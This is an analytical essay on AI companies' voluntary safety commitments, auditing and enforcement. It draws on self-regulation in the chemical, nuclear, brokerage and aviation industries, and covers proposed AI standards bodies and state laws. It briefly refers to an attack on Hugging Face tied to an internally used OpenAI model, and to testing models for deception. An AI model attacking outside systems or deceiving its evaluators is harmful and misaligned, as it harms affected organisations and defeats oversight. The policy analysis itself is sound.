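In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made an unusually demanding promise to pause if a model became dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards and those safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on public roadmaps for safety work and regular risk reports.

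Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped alone, less careful rivals would set the pace of development, and the world might be no safer. It also argued that a single company might be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards in the earlier policy.

The old pledge did fairly well on the first three tests. It described an action, and its trigger served the same purpose as a date. Outsiders could check it only in part, since Anthropic decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. The pledge failed on the penalty for breaking it. Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, and by 2026 a long pause might have lost the company its place at the frontier. In the earlier arithmetic, c had grown enormously while L had stayed about the same.

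Anthropic's reasoning may well be right, but developers were already racing in 2023, and the argument against stopping alone was available then. Anyone who relied on the pledge was relying on a company to stop when stopping would hurt it most and seem most pointless. Anthropic at least changed the text openly, so everybody could see what had been removed. It would have been harder to catch a company that kept the pledge on its website and ignored it.

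The episode also shows the value of a joint promise, which independent drafters can't provide. A company loses much less by pausing if its rivals pause too, so a joint promise could survive pressure that ended Anthropic's separate one. Only the companies can make a joint promise, unless a law compels them all. This is a good argument for including them in the drafting when the subject is mutual restraint, and the employees' July statement on pacing the frontier relied on the same reasoning.

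### The White House accord

Six companies made a joint promise in September, though restraint was not its subject. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each company should:

1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that the models don't break into other systems
2. empower an internal team to check that the controls work
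3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The word "should" makes the steps sound optional, but the last sentence of the text is a promise. The signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the government requires it. A company in difficulty could still argue about what "this" covers.

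According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing, so each can pick its own evaluator and method. The accord also sets no deadlines, although an executive order Trump signed the same day gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence". The SI Force later set a deadline of 31 December for hiring auditors, which gives the third step a date that is not in the accord itself.

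Five of the six signatories (all but xAI) had also made the 2023 commitments, and their record on those allows a rough forecast. All five had published evidence of outside red-teaming by the end of 2024, so they will probably find an outside auditor without much trouble. The breadth of the audit is more doubtful, since only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list.

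The second step looks weakest. In 2023 the companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", and the new accord includes a similar request that they "empower an internal team". A company could meet that wording just by adding a team to its organisation chart. Wang and colleagues looked for documents that identified such a team and showed it had adequate resources or authority, and only Google passed among these five companies.

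None of the four steps requires a company to publish anything. The auditors report to the board committee, and the public learns only what the company decides to release. The accord is weaker in this respect than the 2023 commitments, which included public reports on safety tests and each model's limits. The accord does add board oversight, which could matter more than another published report if directors take it seriously, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether they did.

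### The Paris Call

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call of November, but Google and Meta did not, although both had signed the White House accord weeks earlier.

Much of the text consists of general principles, which no company can clearly break. The promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models is better because people will be able to see whether the framework exists. If it does, they can compare different developers' results, which separate company frameworks do not allow. Until it exists, no particular test or model release would count as a breach. Google and Meta are also absent, so the framework will not cover their models unless they adopt it later.

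Governments' signatures help a little, because a ministry that has signed a framework has some reason to follow up on it, though it may lose interest after an election.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Companies also contributed to the Dumfries House Principles of 4 December, but what they agreed to is harder to establish. King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland in September to consider whether they could support a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then facilitated the confidential discussions in which the text was developed, according to its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The announcement names participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors, but does not identify who wrote the text or list any signatories.

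Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) relays a BBC report that the companies had agreed to the principles, and adds that none had formally signed. Royal sources told the PA news agency that the companies' help with drafting and their presence at the launch showed voluntary support. OpenAI went furthest in public when George Osborne, who runs its work with governments, welcomed the principles in the foundation's announcement, though this fell short of a promise to follow them.

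The text makes some firm statements despite the companies' presence. One principle is that "technical power confers no right to govern". WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that the drafters also wanted developers to address "potential existential risks". According to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), the king said he had heard of robust debate and some disagreement. The discussions were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what the disagreement was about.

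The bold principles place little burden on the companies, however. One of the most specific requires humans to make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, and not merely sign off on it. Armies, courts and hospitals make most of these decisions, so the burden falls mainly on them. The limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems bear directly on developers, but the drafters left those to a future international agreement. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to get a global agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027.

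Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could not keep deciding alone what happens, according to Infobae. The foundation claims only to offer values and limits for judging later choices. The principles are a declaration by the definitions used so far, so it would be unfair to blame them for failing as a commitment and a mistake to count them as one.

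| Test | White House accord, 29 September | Paris Call, November | Dumfries House Principles, 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Partly: four steps, but no measure of how good they must be | Partly: one concrete promise among general principles | Hardly, as far as the companies' own conduct goes |
| Checkable | Partly: a company can name its auditor and committee, but need not publish their reports | Partly: people can see whether the framework exists | No: the companies have nothing to report |
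| Dated | No, though officials later set a date for hiring auditors | The companies have yet to build the framework | No |
| Costly to break | Embarrassment | Embarrassment, before governments as well | Very little, since no company formally signed |

The accord is slightly better than its critics suggest, mainly because its third and fourth steps create things whose existence can be checked. But the companies can still decide how much those things will achieve.

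### What a recorded promise is good for

The best defence of such texts is that they let the public judge companies against their own commitments. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies only because those companies had made commitments. Nobody can accuse Google of breaking the Pro-Human AI Declaration, because Google never accepted it. A text that companies haven't signed can still set out what they ought to do, but it doesn't commit them to doing it.

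When a promise is clearly worded, critics can quickly judge a company against it. Amodei and Altman had promised embedded evaluators the same access as employees, so critics could show at once how far OpenAI's pilots fell short. If Altman had promised to "deepen engagement with external experts", the same pilots would have looked like a complete success.

Promises can also outlast the government that obtained them. The next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments companies made in 2023, which they had said they would follow until regulation covered the same issues. Those commitments still have some value, although few people now seem to remind the companies of them.

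A promise can improve a company's reputation without changing its conduct. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action. The company gains the public's trust when it signs, but evidence of whether it deserved that trust arrives a year or two later, if at all. The study of the 2023 commitments appeared in August 2025, when the companies had long since turned to newer pledges.

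Better drafting would shorten that gap. Wang and colleagues recommend that drafters define what would count as evidence, give different duties to companies with different businesses, and require signatories to report publicly, perhaps after six months. In 2024, for example, the White House gave Meta and Microsoft separate duties in its commitments on sexual images made without consent, because they run different kinds of platform. Anthropic already keeps a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each, though this is the company's own account of its performance.

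Following this advice, the third step of the accord might read, "By 31 March 2027 each company will publish the name of its external auditor, the auditor's report with every redaction marked, and the board's response to each finding." On 1 April, a reader could tell which companies had kept the promise. If Zuckerberg had proposed such a clause, one or two companies might have refused to sign, which would also have been informative.

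A company has to decide for itself whether to make a promise, but outsiders could define what counts as keeping it, including the evidence required and the dates. Companies could then publicly sign or refuse, and people would learn almost as much from a refusal as from a signature. Company engineers could still advise the drafters, for example on which details of a security system would help a thief.

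## Who checks compliance and who punishes a breach

Even a clearly defined promise with a deadline needs someone to check whether the company kept it and someone to penalize the company if it didn't. Most of the argument over participation is about who writes the text, but a company can also escape a strict rule by choosing its own inspectors or helping to decide the penalties.

A company that writes the rule can lower c, the cost of keeping it, by requiring little of itself. If it controls the checking, it can lower p, the chance that outsiders notice a breach, and if it controls the penalty, it can lower L, the loss that follows. If either p or L is low enough, the company does better to break the rule. In the earlier example, keeping the promise cost $50 million and a discovered breach cost $400 million. If friendly judges cut that loss to $40 million, the company does better to break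 the promise even when discovery is certain.

There are still good reasons to let one body fill several of these roles. Inspectors see which clauses don't work, and can get them changed quickly if their colleagues write the rules. Industry engineers also make knowledgeable inspectors. Older industries have tried several combinations of these roles, and researchers have measured some of the results.

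### When the industry did everything itself

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme that every member company had to join. The association wrote codes of practice for areas such as pollution prevention and plant safety. In the early years companies assessed their own progress, and the association required no outside audit. It could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it is not known to have done so in that period.

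King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They used emissions data that the law required plants to report to the government, so they did not depend on what companies told their trade association. Members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that such programmes are hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the effort to others.

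Companies that join the programme may differ from those that don't, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. Membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the study cut their pollution by about 4% a year on average, so members in effect lost about four years of progress.

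The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds. The most likely explanation for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and is widely reported, while steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies therefore had a strong reason to prevent accidents even if the association punished no one, and the programme may have helped them do it.

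If AI companies behave like the chemical companies, a body they run would probably work best against dangers that hurt the developer first, such as the theft of model weights. It would probably work less well against harms to other people that are hard to trace to the developer, such as gradual manipulation of users. The chemical association later required outside certification, so these findings apply only to the period when companies assessed their own compliance.

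### Who pays the auditor

Outside audits are the usual remedy when companies check their own compliance, and the White House accord relies on them. But an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that these audits can achieve little if the company picks the auditor.

Gujarat already required many industrial plants to have yearly pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. For two years, those plants had randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a common fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The remaining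 plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the difference came more from the system than from the auditors' character. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

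The researchers changed several things together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the lottery, the common fund or the repeat measurements. The reduction in pollution also depended on the regulator, which could close a plant, so L was already high when honest auditors raised p.

AI companies today mostly use Gujarat's old system. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. Anthropic pays its outside evaluator, the British firm Faculty, and also works with Faculty's owner, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Firma, która kontroluje Anthopic, jest od niego podwójnie zależna*. Anthropic also sets the terms of Faculty's access. These ties don't show that Faculty will shade its findings, and its reputation gives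 it a reason not to. But most of Gujarat's auditors gave their customers the readings they wanted, even though they also had professional reputations to protect.

Money can also make critics cautious. In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, signed a public statement attacking Anthropic's safety record. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports him saying that numerous safety groups had privately told him they agreed but would not sign for fear of losing relationships or future funding. Hendrycks named none of the groups, so outsiders cannot check this.

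The scientists' federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, so companies would no longer pay their auditors directly. The rest of the Gujarat system would be harder to copy. Gujarat had plenty of auditors to assign at random, while only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model competently. A technician can also measure a chimney's emissions a second time and get a comparable number, but two teams that test the same model for deception may honestly disagree because they used different methods.

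Somebody would also have to decide which evaluators belong on the list. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 critics attacked some existing evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. People who distrust that movement would not be reassured by a lottery that always picked one of its members. A clearinghouse would need to publish its criteria and let evaluators with other backgrounds qualify.

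### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power provides the best case for letting an industry inspect itself. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, reactor operators had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to write operating standards and check whether each plant met them. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how INPO worked.

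INPO regularly sent each plant a team that included engineers on loan from other operators. The team watched the staff at work, wrote a detailed critique and gave the plant a grade. INPO kept the grades from the public, but its president reviewed them with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting each year. A chief executive whose plant had done badly had to face the others, who knew what the grade meant. The industry's insurer considered the grades when setting premiums.

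Safety indicators improved a great deal. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after the accident, so INPO deserves only part of the credit.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests how INPO, the nuclear industry's own oversight body, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission depended on each other. INPO had repeatedly criticised the plant's management, with little effect while the plant could keep running. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the company's leaders left.

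Rees's account points to several conditions that made the institute work. Frontier AI developers meet few of them.

| What helped INPO | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| An accident at one firm threatens them all | Another meltdown could have closed every plant | Partly: an incident brings calls for rules on everyone, but rivals may also win the customers |
| Members lose little by helping each other | Most had local monopolies and could pass costs on to customers | They compete hard for customers, staff and investors |
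| A government regulator stands behind the inspectors | It could shut a plant | No federal agency has a clear power of this kind over models |
| Leaving is expensive | Insurance depended on membership | A company can leave a voluntary body whenever it likes |
| Inspectors can see failures and compare plants | Reactors differ less than AI models, and shutdowns are easy to count | Researchers disagree about how to measure many of the dangers |

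AI companies would find the secrecy of INPO's grades easier to copy than its other features. This secrecy helped nuclear engineers admit mistakes in front of rivals, and the regulator's staff could still read the reports. Without a regulator with the same access, only the AI companies would know the grades, and a company that failed an inspection would answer only to its competitors.

### How FINRA works

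The recent AI proposals are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokers' self-regulatory organisation. FINRA writes the rules, inspects the firms and punishes breaches. This is nominally the same combination that failed in the chemical industry, but FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

The SEC supervises each of FINRA's three jobs. FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC also inspects FINRA. A firm or broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The law generally requires brokerages that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so one that FINRA expels loses most of its business. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm could do it much damage by threatening to withhold fees.

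The supervisor matters because FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, once failed badly at policing dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, which it also owned. *Why do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, so customers paid a gap of at least 25 cents between the buying and selling prices. The association had not stopped this, and in 1996 the SEC censured it and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement.

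Two outsiders found the pattern in public price data, and a government agency had the power to act on it. Outside detection and government enforcement would both be hard to reproduce in frontier AI, where nobody publishes comparable data on what happens during a model's training.

### A FINRA for AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis published a plan for an American standards body that would test frontier models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. According to TechCentral, most of its board would be independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.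 The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day or so.

The White House was considering something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The proposal would have given a larger part in setting the standards to AI companies and to Wall Street firms, which worry about cyberattacks. It was unclear who would pay for the body, which tests it would use or what the SEC would do. The uncertainty about the SEC's role was serious because the agency's expertise is in disclosure to investors, and it knows very little about biological weapons.

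According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, officials had drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed new regulation. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, became public nine days later.

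The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, explain how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. 李 reports that the working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself, since a centre in the Commerce Department already does some of this. The group had also not decided who could join. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face assessment in the first round. Stan notes that nobody had set out what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

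As of early December 2026, the authority was still a plan. One news aggregator reported in October that it had launched, but no more reliable source had confirmed this. The founders had hoped to open it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July 2026 | A body with a mostly independent board | The same body, before release | Nobody at first; later, a model that fails would stay off the American market |
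| The administration, July 2026 | An independent regulator, with AI and financial companies | Unclear | Unclear, though the regulator would report to the SEC |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | A body that three developers are setting up | Auditors it certifies, and perhaps the authority itself | Not set out |
| Dario Amodei, June 2026 | A federal agency, under a statute | Not settled in the outline; Anthropic's later draft bill uses outside evaluators | The agency could block unsafe models |

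The authority borrows FINRA's name recognition but has no equivalent of the SEC, which supervises FINRA. Three companies would found the body that decides what a proper safety test is and which auditors are good enough to run one. If it withdrew an auditor's certificate for being too strict, the auditor would have no outside regulator to appeal to. The founders can also leave, and if they paid equal shares, one departure would cost the authority a third of its budget.

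Good appointments would help, and the candidates under discussion were serious. They included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. The working group had not approached everyone on the list. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was a possible scientific adviser. She would know what auditors need to see, but METR is an evaluator, so she could be advising the body that decides whether to certify METR and its competitors.

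There is a reasonable argument for going ahead with the authority even if it never punished anyone. Three companies can agree on a common form for incident reports in a few months, while Congress might take years. If auditors all used the same tests and the companies published the results, outsiders could compare them. A government that later wanted a real regulator could take over the tests and the trained staff. But the arrangement would resemble the early years of Responsible Care, and the authority's founders have not explained why their members would behave better than the chemical companies did.

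### What the critics want changed

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that international bodies that set rules for banks and against money laundering worked because countries and firms that ignored them suffered for it. TechCentral quotes his conclusion that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". Bill Gates also said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reports. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that they doubted another organisation would solve much, and that companies and politicians sometimes set one up in response to public worry.

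The most useful advice on design comes from three former officials and policy researchers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which appeared in July, nine days after Hassabis's plan. They thought a body under the SEC could be a reasonable answer, but only after its designers had dealt with five problems:

- **Independence.** Companies that pay for their own evaluators resemble the banks that paid rating agencies to grade their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. A majority of public members on the board helps, but those members can acquire new ties to the industry over time.
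- **National security.** The tests would produce findings about weapons and cyberattacks that spies would want. Too much secrecy would turn the body into an annexe of the intelligence services, and too little would leave dangerous abilities unexamined.
- **Legitimacy.** Allied governments may not accept an American body that American companies pay for, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
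- **Access and talent.** An independent evaluator who sees only what the company allows cannot do the job, and most of the people who could do it work for the companies.
- **Measurement.** Researchers have no settled way to assess a frontier model, and a test on one day can't vouch for a system that changes afterwards.

Their first design condition is to separate three functions from the start, in structure and funding. One body would define "safe" and "tested" and take no money from AI companies. The companies would instead pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through an engineering consortium such as MLCommons. Evaluation would be the third function.

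This separation is stricter than FINRA's, and the planned authority would not meet it if its founders pay for the work on standards. Because the condition is only about money, company engineers could still explain how a test works to the people writing the specifications. The weak point is finding neutral funding. Congress can cut a budget, and a foundation that pays for safety standards usually has views on what they should contain, as the Future of Life Institute does.

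The measurement problem also affects when checks should happen. A review in the 30 days before release would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was using the main model only internally. The body Hassabis proposed would have had no reason to examine the model until OpenAI decided to sell it.

### A federal agency

Dario Amodei supports outside testing, but in a June essay he argued for putting an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, in charge, with the legal power to block unsafe models. Under a statute, companies would face a penalty for a breach, which the industry's plan lacks, and they could not withdraw.

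The FAA can punish aircraft manufacturers, but it authorises their employees to do much of the checking on its behalf because it has never had enough engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft. Boeing employees did this work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that the arrangement created conflicts of interest that had put passengers at risk. An AI agency would also be tempted to let companies do the checking, since it would be hiring from the same small group of experts as companies that pay far more.

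Others fear that the White House would misuse such an agency. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Stavros Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the president controls. This worry gained some support in June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to force the suspension of two Anthropic models days after their launch. Anthropic complained that the talks over restoring them followed no rules, protocol or playbook. The government had imposed a severe penalty without a rule written in advance or an agreed way to check compliance.

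An agency working under a detailed statute, with a right of appeal to the courts, would be less arbitrary than that. But like Hassabis's body, it would add to the government's existing powers without removing any, so a determined administration could still use export controls against a company that had passed every test.

### State laws

No federal agency is expected before 2027, so the states are dividing up the work of checking compliance and punishing breaches in their own ways. Under California's SB 53, each developer writes its own safety framework and must follow it. If that framework demands little, an auditor will correctly report that the company complied even though it did little. The penalties are also small, since the attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation. If complying with a rule costs $50 million, a company would have to commit more than 50 violations before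 breaking the rule cost more, even if every violation were discovered and fined at the maximum.

Two more California laws, both signed in 2026, cover those who assess AI systems. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both.

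SB 813 resembles a proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield. The government would decide what results it wanted, license private regulators, and require each company to hire one. Competition should make the private regulators cheaper and better informed than a ministry, but it also gives them a reason to be lenient, because a company will prefer the regulator that approves its models. Clark and Hadfield wanted the government to monitor the results and take licences away from regulators that fell short. To do this, California would need staff who understand the models well enough to notice when a regulator is falling short.

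Hadfield was also one of four experts who advised on a report that Newsom published on 18 November 2026, which recommends giving the state more of the work. California would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The testing would cover models like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors. A shutdown order would cost a frontier company far more than $1 million a day, so L would finally be large. These are only recommendations, but Hashim and colleagues report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on them from January.

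Illinois imposes a firmer duty on audits than the White House accord does. A large developer that skips the audit SB 315 requires from 2028 will be breaking the law, whereas breaching the accord is not illegal. But Illinois has a weaker arrangement for choosing auditors, because the developer commissions its own audit, as the plants in Gujarat did.

New York is trying to do some of the checking itself. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes a centre at Binghamton University where more than 80 scientists will help test advanced AI systems, using a state-backed computing facility. The developers do not choose these testers, but the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it cannot examine unreleased models. It will have somewhat more information from January 2027, when the state's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks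 and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

The states could combine the better parts of these laws fairly cheaply. California's register will list auditors who have met its independence standards. Illinois could choose each developer's auditor by lot from such a list, pay the fee from a fund that all the large developers contribute to, and have a second auditor repeat a few of the tests. At first there might be only five or six qualified auditors, and some would have worked for the developer before. Regulators would have to exclude those from that developer's draw, which could leave two or three candidates for an OpenAI audit until more firms enter the business.

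## Do voluntary commitments delay binding law or prepare it?

The state laws on audits and incident reports followed years of voluntary promises by the same companies. Critics of company participation think such promises delay binding law through displacement, meaning that support for a law weakens because a voluntary scheme already exists. Supporters think the promises show legislators what is feasible.

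When voluntary commitments forestall binding law, economists often call it "preemption". American lawyers use that word for federal law overriding state law, which Anthropic's draft bill would do to some state laws. The White House accord isn't a law, so it cannot do that, but it could lead legislators to think they needn't pass any laws.

### How companies can buy off a campaign

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how voluntary cuts in pollution can displace law. Companies first decide how much to cut. The public sees the result and decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning is expensive because people have to learn about the problem, organise, and lobby against companies that lobby back. If the public does campaign, the strictness of the law depends on how much each side spends.

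Suppose a campaign would cost the public $30 million and produce a law that brings 10 units of safety, each worth $10 million to the public. The public would gain $70 million on balance, the same as it would get from 7 units of voluntary safety without a campaign. But 7 units would not be enough to prevent a campaign, because a law would build on what companies had already done and bring the total above 10. If companies provide 8 units and a campaign would raise the total to 11, the public gains $80 million either way, so 8 units is just enough to remove its reason to campaign.

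In this example, the public gets less safety than the law would have brought, but it is $10 million better off because nobody had to pay for a campaign. The companies gain too, or they would not have made the offer. Maxwell and colleagues prove that both sides gain as long as lobbying by one side doesn't much change how well the other side's lobbying works. Companies offer nothing if campaigning is so expensive that nobody will try it. They may also offer nothing if campaigning is so cheap that preventing it would cost them more than the law.

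The proof relies on assumptions that are doubtful for AI. It treats voluntary action as binding, as it is when a company has already rebuilt its factory. AI companies mostly make promises, and Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted less than three years. If companies promise 8 units and deliver 3, the public has given up a law worth $70 million for safety worth $30 million. The model also assumes that the public can see how much the companies have done, but Wang and colleagues could confirm only about half of what they looked for in the 2023 commitments. The public can also lose if the promise weakens the public's threat to campaign, for example because legislators start saying the problem is under control.

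In a later model, *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A two-year delay probably does more harm in AI than in most industries, because the AI systems that a law would cover may be far more capable by the time it passes.

Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals whose releases American law did not limit. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and states with more conservation-group members per head had lower releases for the same industrial output. These findings support the idea that companies restrain themselves when they fear regulation. They don't show that this restraint kept any law from passing, which is the part of the theory that matters most here.

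The model also gives some support to Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver, because companies that coordinate will sometimes offer restraint that none of them would offer alone. But the public benefits only if their joint promise is binding.

### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary action reduces demand for law. They ran experiments on three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. They told respondents about environmental programmes in which companies voluntarily limit their own conduct, and measured how this affected support for government regulation.

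Fairly modest programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking much stricter rules, even though activists might be expected to be harder to satisfy and officials to know better than voters how little a voluntary programme can require. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, so a scheme with only partial membership is less likely to displace a law.

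By this measure, the White House accord and the Paris Call are imperfect ways to displace a law, because large companies are missing from both. But the finding is awkward for supporters of joint promises, because promises that cover the whole industry are the most likely both to survive competition and to reduce support for a law.

The experiments concerned the environment and measured survey answers, which may not predict votes on a bill. Respondents may also have been reasoning sensibly, since a person who learns that companies have cut their pollution has somewhat less reason to want a law against it. Their lower support for a law would be a mistake only if the companies had done less than they thought.

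*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, which discusses Malhotra and colleagues' work, found an effect in the opposite direction. Its two studies examined public support for laws requiring a practice that companies had already adopted. Company announcements could increase support, perhaps because they led people to see the issue as one that needed regulation, but the effect depended on the respondent's politics.

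Both results can be right because they concern different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the voluntary programme, while the other researchers asked about laws requiring what companies already did. If the same pattern holds for AI, voluntary commitments will help a law that copies them and hurt one that goes further.

### From company frameworks to California law

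California's SB 53 fits that pattern well. Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. The Seoul commitments extended the practice to more companies, and SB 53 then required large frontier developers to publish a framework.

California's legislators cited the voluntary frameworks in the bill's findings, writing that major developers had already made them an industry best practice but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would formalise what the company and several rivals already did.

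| | Seoul company commitments, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that chose to sign | Developers that pass a computing threshold and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety framework | Publish one by the next summit | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Changes to the framework | No set procedure | Publish any material change within 30 days, with a reason |
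| Serious incidents | No duty to report to a government | Report to the state, normally within 15 days |
| A model too dangerous to control | Do not develop or deploy it | No general duty to stop |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The law is stricter than the voluntary commitments on almost all aspects of disclosure. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Companies can't avoid the law by declining to sign, as they can with a voluntary commitment.

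The law does not include the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company could not control. It leaves that choice to each developer's own framework. The law took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months later.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it. Someone who thinks voluntary commitments displace binding law could argue that the companies' frameworks gave him a softer option. In his veto message, Newsom gave a different reason, that the bill singled out models by their size and cost regardless of whether people used them in risky settings.

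The frameworks therefore seem to have influenced what California's law says more than whether the state passed one. Legislators were already trying to regulate frontier models when most companies had no framework. When they tried again, they had a working example that large developers found hard to oppose, and they settled for a law fairly close to it. The outside audits have since returned in Illinois, which suggests that accepting a weaker law first did not rule out a stricter one later.

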